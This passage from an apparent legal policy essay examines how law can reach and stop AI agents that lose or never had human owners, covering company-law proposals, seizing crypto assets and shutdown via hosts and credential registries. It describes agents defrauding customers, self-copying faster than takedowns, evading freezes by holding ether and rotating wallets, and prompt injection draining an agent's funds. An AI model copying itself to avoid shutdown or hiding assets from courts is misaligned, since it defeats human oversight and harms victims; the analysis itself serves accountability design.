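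However, an agent that never had a human owner could not form an A-corp as proposed, because nobody could fill in the ownership record. This would exclude an ownerless fourth-generation descendant in an experiment like Spore.fun, as well as any agent whose creator insisted on staying anonymous. Someone could volunteer to become the owner, as a finder would under Fagan's proposal, but would take on a company whose past conduct might bring lawsuits. An agent could also pay somebody to pose as its owner.

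Dropping the requirement would let an agent register with no human behind it. Victims would then have a company to sue, but thin identity would be lost, and anyone who wanted to hide could register an agent without giving a name. As designed, an A-corp helps with agents that lose their owners after registration but does very little for agents that are ownerless from the start.

### Argentina's automated companies

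Argentina's government has proposed something similar in a bill to overhaul company law, which it sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, describes a general move towards freedom of contract, with new legal forms for the digital economy and AI.

One of these forms is the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company, which could use AI to run its business and make administrative decisions. According to Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, Article 14 of the bill requires such a company to declare in its charter that it is automated and to include "Automatizada" in its name. The company would answer with its own assets for harm its AI agents caused. Articles 258 to 265 of the bill also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas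 sin participación humana* (2026) reports that these could operate wholly or partly by themselves, using governance software and blockchain records, and that the original bill did not require a responsible human.

A company without human managers would still need members. Article 1 of the government's preliminary draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business, share in its benefits and bear its losses. An AI agent is not a person, so it could run a company but not found one. The bill would therefore exclude the same agents that the A-corp excludes.

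President Javier Milei defended the plan in the Financial Times. The minister responsible, Federico Sturzenegger, argued in the Senate that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei within days, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

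Harari warns that an automated company could use its rights to own land, lend money and take its opponents to court, all at great speed. The victim of an agent has a narrower interest and would generally be better off with a company to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think Milei has the right instinct, and reply to Harari that agents are entering these systems with or without names. They object, however, that the bill lacks a digital registry, keys and disclosure of the ultimate owners. Without these, a victim cheated by an unnamed program might know that an automated company had to pay but not which one, and the word "Automatizada" in the company's name wouldn't help.

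The bill met resistance in the Senate, where committee debate stalled until the governing party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes the automated company as one of the most disputed parts of the bill. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person after all.

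Bullrich spoke of human control, but also said that the management body should include at least one *legal* person with the skills to control automated systems, and a company is a legal person. If the final wording accepted any company, one automated company might supervise another, much like Bayern's plan for two LLCs that own each other. Requiring a named human at the end of the chain would prevent this. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, has human responsibility in its title and deals with identifying companies' real owners.

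El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on 20 August that the government's bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee. iProfesional expected no vote in the full Senate before the second week of September, and there seems to be no later report of one.

### A human company above the agent's company

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes achieving much of this with existing European company law. An AI system would run an operating company, which could own assets, make contracts and sell services. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and serve as its director. It could veto the AI's decisions, shut the AI down or take over the business. Brensing reports that a pilot using Cypriot companies is under development.

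Brensing calls the structure reversible, meaning that the humans can withdraw the AI's autonomy, not that they can undo what it has already done. If the AI sent €100,000 in cryptocurrency to a fraudster on Monday and the holding company took over on Tuesday, the money would probably be gone.

The plan provides for more supervision than the A-corp does. The operating company would keep secure logs of important decisions, publish quarterly reports and have an independent audit every year. A crime, a serious security breach or forbidden activity such as weapons development would immediately suspend the AI's autonomy. Repeated, well-founded complaints would lead to a review. Somebody would therefore have a duty to watch the agent and the legal authority to stop it.

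Brensing is less clear about who would pay. The holding company is supposed to bear "ultimate legal liability", but an owner would not normally owe the operating company's debts. Elsewhere, Brensing relies on courts to pierce the corporate veil when somebody has used the structure to avoid legal obligations. The English and American cases show that victims cannot count on that. The holding company could solve the problem by guaranteeing the operating company's debts in writing, though the guarantee would be worth only as much as the holding company's own assets.

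The operating company's stated purposes could also leave less money for victims. Half of its net profit would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. If the company made a net profit of €200,000 a year for five years, it would pay out €500,000 that a victim in the sixth year could not normally recover. If the company were dissolved, its remaining assets would go to the same purposes. Company law would ordinarily require creditors to be paid first, and the company's articles should include that rule.

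The structure also depends on a human who can die or lose interest. If the person who controls the holding company dies, the heirs may inherit the shares without knowing that they now supervise an AI. The operating company keeps trading, and nobody uses the veto. It would help to add Guernsey's rule for purpose trusts, which requires the deed to provide for a successor to the enforcer.

### Why an agent would register

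An action in rem does not require the agent to register anywhere, but it works only if the court can take control of the money. Company-based proposals could make the money easier to reach, but only if the agent, or somebody acting for it, chooses to use a company.

Honest owners would have good reasons to register. A company can make enforceable contracts and sue customers who do not pay. It would presumably protect its owners' personal assets, as other companies do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also expect customers and suppliers to want to check that an agent has authority to act, that its company can pay and that somebody will be accountable if things go wrong. They propose making registration compulsory in high-stakes areas such as finance and health care.

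These incentives are strongest where people rely on promises. A hospital buying a year of translation, for example, would want to know whom it could sue. The incentives are weaker in cryptocurrency trading, where the two sides often exchange tokens in a single transaction that software completes in full or not at all. Neither side has to trust the other to pay later, so they have little need for a court. An agent that makes its money this way could gain little from registration, which would also make that money easier to seize.

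An agent that cheats has even less reason to register. It might also register one company, keep a small amount of money there to reassure customers, and send its profits to a private wallet. The company's ownership records would be accurate, but it would have almost nothing to pay a victim with unless the law also required it to hold enough capital. Compulsory registration has the same weakness, since a government cannot fine an owner nobody can find. To enforce it, other businesses would have to refuse service to unregistered agents.

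Registration would work best if it happened early, while the agent still had an owner who wanted the benefits. A trader who formed an A-corp to open a bank account would leave behind a company that victims could sue after the trader's death, but any wallet the trader had kept secret would remain outside the system. These proposals could therefore reduce the number of agents that become ownerless by accident, while having much less effect on people who set out to create ownerless agents.

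### A shield for the people who profit

Limited liability gives owners a reason to register, but it may also protect them from the consequences of what their agents do. Brensing discusses an argument by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) that companies would use AI personhood to shift responsibility onto artificial entities. This concern helped defeat a 2017 European Parliament proposal to create "electronic persons". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that human actors could hide behind "synthetic fronts". It argues that a corporation's decisions can be traced back to humans, whereas a personified AI might leave responsibility with an entity that nobody can meaningfully punish.

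Suppose an investor puts $20,000 into an A-corp, collects $300,000 in dividends over two years and leaves only the original $20,000 in the company. The agent then cheats a customer out of $200,000. The customer can take the company's $20,000 but normally cannot recover the other $180,000 from the investor. An ordinary LLC already allows this, and an A-corp would at least make the investor's name public.

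AI management creates one new difficulty for claimants who try to pierce the veil by showing that an owner misused the company. In an A-corp, the AI might have decided by itself to pay the dividends and take the risks, so the investor could truthfully say that they had only received the money. American law on voidable transfers could still help, because it sometimes lets creditors recover money that a company gave away when it was insolvent or had too little left for its business, without proving that anyone meant to cheat them. But the customer in this example would have to show that $20,000 was too little for the risks the agent was taking.

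Dividing an agent's business among several companies would make the problem worse. Brensing cites a proposal by Okuno and Okuno (2025) for a *series LLC*, in which one master company runs the AI and each use of it gets a legally separate compartment with its own assets. If the agent's trading compartment made $1 million and its lending compartment lost a customer's $200,000, the customer might be unable to collect from the trading profits. That may suit investors who want to limit each risk, but it leaves victims with less money to claim against than a single fund would.

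Brensing replies that responsibility is already spread among developers, operators and data suppliers, and that one company designed to bear it would be easier to sue. This is a fair answer only if the company has money and victims can sue anyone who was careless as well as the company.

The objection is much weaker when an agent has no owner, because the fund then has no one to shield. If a dead trader's agent holds $80,000, letting the agent's victims claim the money protects no wrongdoer. English shipping law offers a sensible model for the other cases. A shipowner who comes to court to defend an arrested ship becomes personally liable for the whole claim, even if the ship is worth less. A law on agents could likewise let victims take the fund while keeping their claims against anyone who carelessly built, released or ran the agent. An anonymous founder who came to court to defend the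 wallet would then become personally liable too.

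## Whether anyone can reach the assets

A court can award a victim $50,000 from an agent's wallet, and a statute can make the Crown the wallet's owner, but neither the award nor the statute transfers the tokens. All the frameworks give somebody a legal right on the assumption that control will follow. Whether it does depends mainly on the kind of asset the agent holds.

Suppose the dead trader's agent has divided up its $80,000. It keeps $20,000 in an account at an exchange, and its own wallet holds $20,000 in stablecoins and $20,000 in ether. It has sent the last $20,000, also in ether, to a *smart contract*, a program on the blockchain that holds tokens and pays them out by set rules. Nobody can change this contract's rules. A customer whom the agent cheated now wants to be paid.

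| Asset | Who can freeze or move it | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange account | The exchange | Order the exchange to freeze the account or hand over the money |
| Stablecoins in the agent's wallet | The agent can move them; the issuer can freeze or cancel them | Order the issuer to freeze them, or to cancel them and issue replacements |
| Ether in the agent's wallet | Anyone with the private key | Authorise a search for the key, or wait until the coins reach a company |
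| Ether in an unchangeable contract | Nobody, except as the program allows | Act against people and companies that deal with the contract |

### An order against persons unknown

An exchange has the private keys to its customers' coins, so a court only has to give the exchange an order. The agent can keep sending instructions, but the exchange will ignore them. The customer will have difficulty getting an order without a defendant.

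English courts allow claims against *persons unknown*, whom the claimant describes by what they did. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), hackers locked a Canadian insurance company's computers, and the company's own insurer paid the hackers 109.25 bitcoin, then worth about $950,000. Investigators traced 96 of the coins to an account at the exchange Bitfinex, and the High Court froze those coins without knowing who had opened the account. In *Ion Science*, the case about where a bitcoin is located, the court froze the unknown fraudsters' assets worldwide and ordered exchanges to disclose what they knew about the accounts.

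The fraudsters may ignore such an order, but an exchange usually cannot. Anyone who knows about a freezing order and helps somebody break it is in contempt of court. The order would probably secure the first $20,000, provided the customer could find out which exchange held it and the exchange did business somewhere that respects English orders.

A claimant cannot always sue an unknown person. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a woman injured by a hit-and-run driver could not sue the driver, because nobody could identify the driver or deliver the claim. Victims of crypto fraud can often sue unknown fraudsters because they have a wallet address. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2022), the judge let the claimant deliver the court papers by sending a token to the fraudsters' wallets.

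Those cases presumably involved a human thief. If the trader's agent cheated the customer on its own after the trader's death, a claim against "the persons who defrauded me" may have no defendant. The customer could instead sue whoever owns or controls the wallet, including heirs who have never heard of it. That would work best if the customer was claiming particular stolen coins, because the heirs have no better right to those coins than the agent's owner had.

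The customer would also have to prove where the coins went. D'Aloia's claim against Bitkub, a Thai exchange, failed at trial in 2024 because the evidence did not show that the stolen stablecoins had reached the Bitkub account at issue. An agent that regularly mixes its customers' money and spreads it over many wallets would make the money even harder to trace.

### Stablecoins and their issuers

A court may be able to reach the stablecoins in the agent's own wallet more easily than the ether, even though only the agent's key can authorise a transfer of either. A stablecoin is an entry in a smart contract that its issuer wrote. Many issuers can make that contract refuse transfers from a particular address, which freezes the issuer's tokens there. They can also *burn* tokens, which permanently removes them from circulation.

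Both methods appear in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a rule proposed by FinCEN and OFAC, the US Treasury's financial crime and sanctions arms. It notes that federal courts fairly often order an issuer to burn tokens and issue the same amount to a government-controlled wallet. A court can therefore have the agent's second $20,000 moved without obtaining the key.

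Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, USDT, reported in April 2026 that it had frozen more than $4.4 billion, over $2.1 billion of it connected to US authorities, and had worked with over 340 law enforcement agencies on more than 2,300 cases. By November the total had passed $7 billion, according to the Korean news report *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026). The report also describes a new task force through which Tether, the blockchain Tron and the analysis firm Chainalysis plan to freeze criminal money without waiting for complaints, but the task force has no verified results yet.

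Freezing USDT does not always require a court order. The law firm EMM Legal's guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* explains that Tether often freezes an address at investigators' request before any formal proceedings begin. This speed matters because an agent with any warning could exchange its stablecoins for ether in seconds.

Tether's April figures average about $1.9 million per case. Many cases may be small, but a customer who has lost $20,000 could still struggle to interest the police. A freeze alone also doesn't pay anyone, because the tokens stay where they are until a court orders replacements. If the freeze was a mistake, an ownerless agent has nobody to challenge it.

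### What the GENIUS Act requires

U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows an issuer licensed in the United States to issue stablecoins only if it has the technical ability to obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its stablecoins, and will obey it. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal.

The definition does not require the order to name an owner. FinCEN and OFAC interpret "account" to include a wallet address, so an order could list the address of the dead trader's agent. Under their proposal, issuers must also act on tokens that have passed to people who were never their customers. Attribution and veil-piercing are harder to use when an agent's creator has vanished.

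The Act is less useful to a private claimant than to a prosecutor. A lawful order must be "final and valid" and issued under federal law, such as a seizure warrant. The customer's judgment from a California state court or temporary freezing order from London might not fit that definition. The customer would then have to rely on other laws, which can still oblige an issuer to obey a state court.

Foreign issuers, such as El Salvador-based Tether, are a harder case. Exchanges and similar businesses may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin in the United States unless the issuer can and does obey lawful orders. If it refuses, the Treasury can formally notify it of the breach. If the issuer still hasn't complied after 30 days, the Treasury must announce a ban on trading the coin through such businesses, and the ban takes effect 30 days later. An issuer that knowingly keeps offering the coin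 to Americans risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. These rules threaten the issuer's business, but an agent can do a lot in the two months before the ban takes effect.

The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the main banking regulator finished its rules in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate process. The proposal from FinCEN and OFAC would not apply until 12 months after they issue a final version, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

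Even then, issuers would have no general duty to look for suspicious agents. The April proposal would not require them to report suspicious transfers between other people, because FinCEN expected such reports to provide little information for the effort involved. A further proposal would limit identity checks to an issuer's direct customers. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the agencies considered it unfeasible to check every holder. Most people get their stablecoins from an exchange or from each other, so an issuer will often not know who controls a wallet. The issuer can freeze an agent's money, but someone else has to notice the agent and complain first.

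Sanctions are the exception, because under the proposal an issuer controls its stablecoins through the smart contract even when they are in a stranger's wallet. It can be liable for serving a sanctioned person without knowing it, and Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it is unclear how an issuer would recognise such a person behind an unlisted address. If an untethered agent belonged to somebody in North Korea, as in Pearson's example, the issuer of its stablecoins could be breaking the law with every transfer. Issuers therefore have reason to be wary of wallets with no identifiable owner, though most ownerless agents will have no connection to a sanctioned person.

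### Taking money without a conviction

A government can also take an agent's money through *civil forfeiture*. Like the arrest of a ship, this is an action in rem, so it does not need a known or living owner. In the United States, the government does not have to convict anyone, but it must prove that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime, for example as the proceeds of fraud.

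Forfeiture cases often involve money that a company can hand over. In November 2024, prosecutors brought a case against more than $5.5 million in stablecoins that they linked to drug trafficking. The case was named after an account at the exchange Binance. FinCEN and OFAC record that the court ordered the forfeiture by default in February 2026. An undefended case against an ownerless agent's account could proceed similarly.

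England and Wales have had similar powers over crypto since April 2024, under amendments to the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. A magistrates' court can freeze a wallet if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the coins come from crime or that somebody intends to use them for it. The court can later order forfeiture on the balance of probabilities. The freezing power covers only wallets that a company with a UK connection runs for its customers. If the coins are in self-custody, officers can seize devices or papers that may reveal a key and use the key to transfer the coins to a wallet they control.

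Forfeiture's need for a crime could be a serious obstacle when no human was involved. Fraud requires dishonest intent, and an AI agent has none that the criminal law recognises. If the trader told the agent to cheat people, the money it made is the proceeds of the trader's crime, even after the trader's death. If the agent learned to cheat by itself two years later, it is doubtful that anybody committed fraud. Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent would help, but they proposed it for civil liability. I think a legislature would have to say expressly that forfeiture covers money an agent obtained by conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

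Forfeiture does not help when an agent causes losses without a crime. If a careless error makes a trading bot send a customer's money to the wrong address, the customer is harmed, but the bot's remaining funds are not the proceeds of crime.

### The case of 127,271 bitcoin

No exchange or issuer controls the third part of the agent's money, the ether in its own wallet, but governments have taken very large sums from such wallets.

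In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn filed a civil forfeiture action against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. The Justice Department called it the largest forfeiture action in its history. Prosecutors alleged that the coins were proceeds of fraud and money laundering by Chen Zhi, chairman of a Cambodian business group whose compounds used forced labour to run investment scams. They were able to bring the case even though Chen was still at large.

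According to the complaint, Chen had personally held the keys to the coins. By the time prosecutors filed it, the coins were already in US government custody, and prosecutors did not explain in the complaint how they got there. Elliptic, a blockchain analysis firm, connected them to coins taken in 2020 from LuBian, a bitcoin mining business. Other researchers had found that LuBian's wallets used keys weak enough for an attacker to guess. A Chinese state agency has accused the United States of carrying out the 2020 theft.

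Whatever happened, the government had control of the coins before it asked a court for title. The same was true of the 69,370 Silk Road bitcoin. Investigators generally get control by obtaining the key from a suspect, a device, or a company that holds it. Sometimes the key is weak enough for them to work out. A forfeiture judgment does not give them another way to get control.

Some of these routes are closed when an agent has no owner. There is no suspect to strike a deal with, and if the agent generated its key in a trusted execution environment, as TEE_HEE did, there may be no copy outside that hardware. However, TEE.fail, a 2025 academic paper, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several current designs of this hardware. A court could order a hosting company to hand over the machine to experts, though the only copy of the key may be lost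 if the machine loses power.

A claimant could also ask the agent to return the money, since it can sign a transfer itself. Strangers have already persuaded agents such as Lobstar Wilde to send them large sums, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent called AIxbt that lost $100,000 of ether when an attacker injected a command. A developer could design an agent to obey court orders that carry the court's digital signature. Without a way to verify orders, the agent would be as likely to pay a fraudster with a forged order as a real victim.

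### A contract that nobody owns

The last $20,000 is in a smart contract that no one can change. The leading case on such contracts is *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), which concerned Tornado Cash, a *mixer* on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposited equal amounts in a shared pool and later withdrew them to new addresses, so outsiders could not easily match withdrawals to deposits. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and in 2022 the Treasury added it and the addresses of its smart contracts to the sanctions list.

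Six users sued. The statute let the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest, and the users argued that the contracts were not property. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed about the contracts that could not be changed. It reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that an owner can normally exclude other people from it. In 2020, more than 1,000 volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to alter or delete these contracts. After that, nobody could stop anyone, including the North Koreans, from using them.

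The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services. The court answered that a smart contract of this kind is not a legal contract, because there is no other party to agree with, and not a service, because nobody performs work when someone uses it. The court saw the danger of leaving such software outside the sanctions but held that only Congress could extend the statute to cover it.

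The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the next month a judge in Texas barred the department from enforcing the old sanctions. The people involved were easier to reach than Tornado Cash's code. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

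The decision concerns the meaning of one word in a sanctions statute and applies to Tornado Cash's software, not the ether held in it. A user who could withdraw a deposit with a secret code still owned something valuable. If the agent can withdraw its $20,000 the same way, a court would very probably treat that money as property and deal with it like the ether in the agent's wallet.

The law is less clear if the contract will never release the money. On the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, something that no one can use or exclude others from may not be property. If so, the Crown could not take the money as bona vacantia, a trustee could not hold it, and no victim could claim it. An English court might disagree, because the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* leaves the limits of its new category of property open. Even then, the ruling would make no practical difference, because nobody could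 carry out an order to pay the money.

A contract that keeps operating falls between these cases. An agent could deploy one that pays the agent's server bill every month for ten years or, as Marino and Juels imagine, one that runs a pyramid scheme and continues to attract victims. No one can redirect the money inside such a contract, but a court may be able to reach whoever receives the payments. Marino and Juels recommend research into kill switches for contracts that agents deploy. A developer would have to include the switch from the start, and after *Van Loon* this might also make the contract easier to treat as property.

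The kind of asset a contract holds can matter more than whether anyone can change the contract. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 of USDC at the mixer's addresses. Circle could do this even though no one controlled the mixer's code, because the USDC was recorded in Circle's own contract.

### Whether an agent can do without exchanges

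Many regulators assume they can leave self-custody largely alone because people eventually want ordinary money. They reason that a thief who wants to pay rent or salaries has to sell coins through an exchange that checks its customers' identities, where a court can intervene. Marino and Juels agree that exchanges, crypto cash machines and companies that keep customers' keys are places where governments can sometimes exert control. They also list ways to avoid that control, such as using an exchange in a country without such rules, choosing a stablecoin with weak checks, or passing the money through a mixer.

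An agent needs ordinary money much less than a thief does, because it doesn't have to buy food or pay rent. Its main costs are computing, data and calls to AI models, and a growing number of sellers accept crypto for these. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called x402, in which a website answers a request with a price, the agent's software pays it, and the website delivers the data or service, all without the agent needing an account. The agent could also earn money from other agents this way, without using a bank.

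This economy is still small. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of just over $3 million in trade between agents on one platform, Virtuals, and report that x402 had only early adopters at the beginning of 2026. Allen and colleagues observe that crypto is still not widely used for payments in general. Companies that sell computing for crypto have to pay their own bills in dollars, so some of the agent's money soon reaches an exchange in the supplier's name. By then the money belongs to the supplier, who has given value for it, and the agent's victim normally has no claim to it.

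The payment systems designed for agents also rely heavily on stablecoins, because sellers do not want a currency that may lose a tenth of its value overnight. An agent that uses stablecoins to avoid centralised exchanges holds money that the issuer can freeze worldwide. To avoid both the exchanges and the issuer, it would have to hold something like ether, accept its price swings, and find either suppliers who take it or a decentralised exchange that will swap it when a payment is due. The GENIUS Act's rules for businesses that trade stablecoins do not apply to a decentralised exchange's software or to people who only supply tokens to its pools.

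An agent could therefore keep its savings in ether and convert only a few dollars' worth to stablecoins at a time, leaving an issuer very little to freeze. It could also keep moving its money to new addresses. According to an indictment that FinCEN and OFAC cite, the operators of Garantex, a sanctioned crypto exchange, moved its stablecoins to a new wallet every day to avoid detection. An agent could do this every hour without people to organise it, paying only the transaction fees.

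Regulators have proposed extending some rules but dropped a plan to extend others. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* that an August proposal would extend liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges. In November, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on many more cross-border transfers and to include crypto (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

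On present evidence, the leverage argument holds for most agents that have real money, because they have exchange accounts, hold stablecoins or own tokens they must sell to somebody. It is weakest for a careful agent that saves in ether and has modest costs. Such an agent may be rare today, but it is the kind most likely to keep running long after its owner is gone.

Better data could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could sample wallets that agents control and measure how much of the money is in tokens an issuer can freeze, and how much of the agents' spending goes to companies that obey court orders. Courts and police could publish what share of the money they recovered in each case, by type of asset, and how long the coins stayed in place after the first complaint. Researchers could also give an agent some ether but no bank or exchange account, and see whether it could earn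 enough to cover its expenses for a year without dealing with any company that asked who it was. If agents regularly passed that test while holding few stablecoins, control over exchanges and issuers would no longer be enough to reach their assets.

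## Who has the power and the duty to stop the agent

Taking an agent's money does not necessarily stop it. Suppose a court has frozen the exchange account and stablecoins of the dead trader's agent, but the trader paid for its server until next March. The agent can keep persuading customers to send it money. It will probably halt when the server contract ends, unless someone who profits from its work pays to renew the contract.

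Stopping the agent does not move its money or cancel its promises. Suppose the unchangeable contract that holds $20,000 of the agent's ether is a lending program, and the agent has borrowed $12,000 against that ether. The program will automatically sell the ether if its value falls below $15,000. Once stopped, the agent could no longer repay part of the loan when prices fell. Customers who had paid it in advance would not receive what they bought, and the agent would not answer them.

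### Withdrawing the right to sign

An owner can require a second signature for payments from the agent's wallet, or use a smart contract wallet that accepts the agent's key up to a daily limit and lets the owner cancel that key. Cancelling the key is the least destructive way to restrain an agent, because the money stays in place. But the agent may already have given other programs permission to draw tokens from the wallet, and somebody has to cancel those permissions too. The agent can also still do harm without spending money, such as by sending phishing emails from a prepaid server.

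Only a person who holds the second key or the power to cancel can stop the agent. That person must do so if a contract or trust deed requires it. For example, a deed might require a trustee to suspend the agent after a 20 per cent loss. Otherwise, the person has at most a general duty to take reasonable care. If the agent generated its own key, as TEE_HEE did, there may be no one who can withdraw that key.

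### Ending access to computing and models

A hosting company can switch off the agent's server, and a company that sells access to a language model can close the agent's account. Both usually reserve this right in their terms of service, but neither has a general duty to check whether a customer is still alive.

The host has more power to stop an agent than the model company does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system called Sentry that monitors agents from separate hardware. NVIDIA states that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. A model company is easier to replace. As Qu and colleagues note, services such as OpenRouter sell model access for cryptocurrency, and an agent that runs an open model on a rented machine needs no model company.

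Switching off one program may leave others running. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an organisation that shuts down a supervising agent while the helpers it started keep running unnoticed. They recommend that the supervisor pass on the shutdown signal, that each helper stop by itself after a set time, and that the platform cap the helpers' number and spending. Time limits and caps are more useful for an agent whose owner may die, because they can work with nobody there, while the signal works only if somebody shuts down the supervisor.

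An agent that deliberately copies itself is harder to stop. Qu and colleagues express the condition for its survival as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

where the first term is the rate at which new copies start working and the second is the rate at which others remove them. Suppose 30 copies are running and the agent starts three more each day. If hosts remove four a day, the last copy disappears after a month. If hosts remove only two a day, 60 copies are running by then.

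Microsoft was in a similar race in October 2020 against Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers. Using a US court order and help from companies abroad, it set out to disable 69 of the network's core servers, and the operators tried to add 59 more. Microsoft soon reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128, but Trickbot recovered and stayed active for more than a year. A capable agent might rebuild itself without the human operators Trickbot relied on. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 warning from Anthropic that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, which could leave no hosting company that could be asked to shut them down.

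Pearson warns that repeated shutdowns could also produce agents that are harder to shut down, as an imperfect antibiotic produces resistant bacteria, because the agents best at evading shutdown survive to copy themselves. Platforms already offer agents that have no kill switch and copy themselves when someone tries to stop them.

### A court order to the host

A court can order the host to use its power to stop the agent, even if the host has done nothing wrong. In the Ooki DAO case, an American court ordered hosting and domain-name companies to take down a website whose operators never came to court. English courts regularly order internet providers to block websites that sell counterfeit goods. In *Cartier v British Telecommunications* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the trade-mark owner should normally pay the provider's costs of complying, because the provider is innocent. By the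 same reasoning, an agent's victim might have to pay the host's costs of switching off the server.

An American federal injunction binds the parties to the case and anyone else who knows of it and actively helps them disobey it. A host that only keeps renting out a server could argue that it is not actively helping, so a claimant should try to make the host a party.

A court order is simpler when the agent's developer is still around to receive it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the Hugging Face break-in, and asked for an injunction. If the court grants it, OpenAI will have to obey. An order about an ownerless agent must go to companies that only provide it with services, and the claimant has to find them first. The agent may also have chosen a host in a country that ignores foreign orders.

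### Ships without a flag

If companies refused to serve unregistered agents, nobody would have to wait for a court to stop one. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, takes this idea from maritime law, under which a ship without a nationality has no country to protect it. In a passage quoted by Pearson, she calls an unregistered agent a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", and says "every compliant provider may refuse it". A company hosting the agent would not have to know who owned it or prove that it had harmed anyone.

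The law on stateless ships is less settled than this comparison suggests. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. Countries disagree about whether statelessness alone also allows them to seize the ship. In *Molvan v Attorney-General for Palestine* (1948), British judges upheld the seizure of a stateless ship carrying immigrants to Palestine. But no country has a general duty to board stateless ships, and Rajagopalan's rule likewise allows a provider to refuse the agent without requiring it to do so.

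Pearson suggests starting with computing, which every agent needs, and perhaps making businesses liable for the conduct of unregistered agents they deal with. That liability would come close to a duty to turn such agents away, because a host that might have to pay for a customer's $50,000 fraud would check registrations carefully. Pearson concedes that agents could use stolen credentials, privately owned machines or hosts that ignored the rule, so it would mainly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Shipowners have avoided strict registries in another way, by registering in countries with lax checks.

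Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. A former Morgan Stanley executive they quote says this is because banks have no agreed standard for verifying an agent, checking what the customer authorised, or deciding who is liable.

### Credentials that expire

Blycha and colleagues set out a detailed design for such a registry. If the trader had registered the agent before dying, the public entry would show that an identified person stood behind it, but not the person's name. The registrar would know the name and disclose it when the law required.

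The trader would also sign a mandate setting the limits of the agent's authority. The mandate would be written partly in ordinary language and partly in rules a computer can apply, and the agent would receive a digital credential based on it. Before each regulated act, a separate program would check the act against the rules and allow it, refuse it or refer it to the trader. A bank dealing with the agent would run its own check. Any helper the agent created would need its own registration and credential, and would have no more authority than the agent.

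The trader could revoke the agent's authority at any time. The mandate could also make revocation automatic, for example if the agent broke its terms or made an unregistered copy. The trader's system would notify the businesses that deal with the agent, and every helper's credential would become invalid too. A bank that missed the message might still accept the agent's credential until it expired, so credentials that last 24 hours would limit this gap to a day.

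Blycha and colleagues call this a "legal kill switch". It ends the agent's *authority*, and businesses in the system will then refuse to deal with the agent, but the program may keep running. A host's controls could stop the program at the same time. The trader could also narrow the agent's authority instead of ending it, for instance by letting it close existing trades but not open new ones.

The design excludes ownerless agents. Blycha and colleagues call an agent an "orphan" if its deployer is dead, defunct or hidden, or was never a legal person. They argue that if agents must register before they can do business, an agent with no responsible person cannot enter the lawful economy, so the question of who answers for it does not arise.

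This argument works better for an agent that never had an owner than for one that loses its owner later. When the trader died, the agent would still have a valid credential. Expiry would help only if a human had to renew the credential. If the trader's software renewed it every night, it could remain valid until somebody reported the death. A monthly identity check would normally limit the delay to a month, but someone would still have to answer for that month and deal with the wallet.

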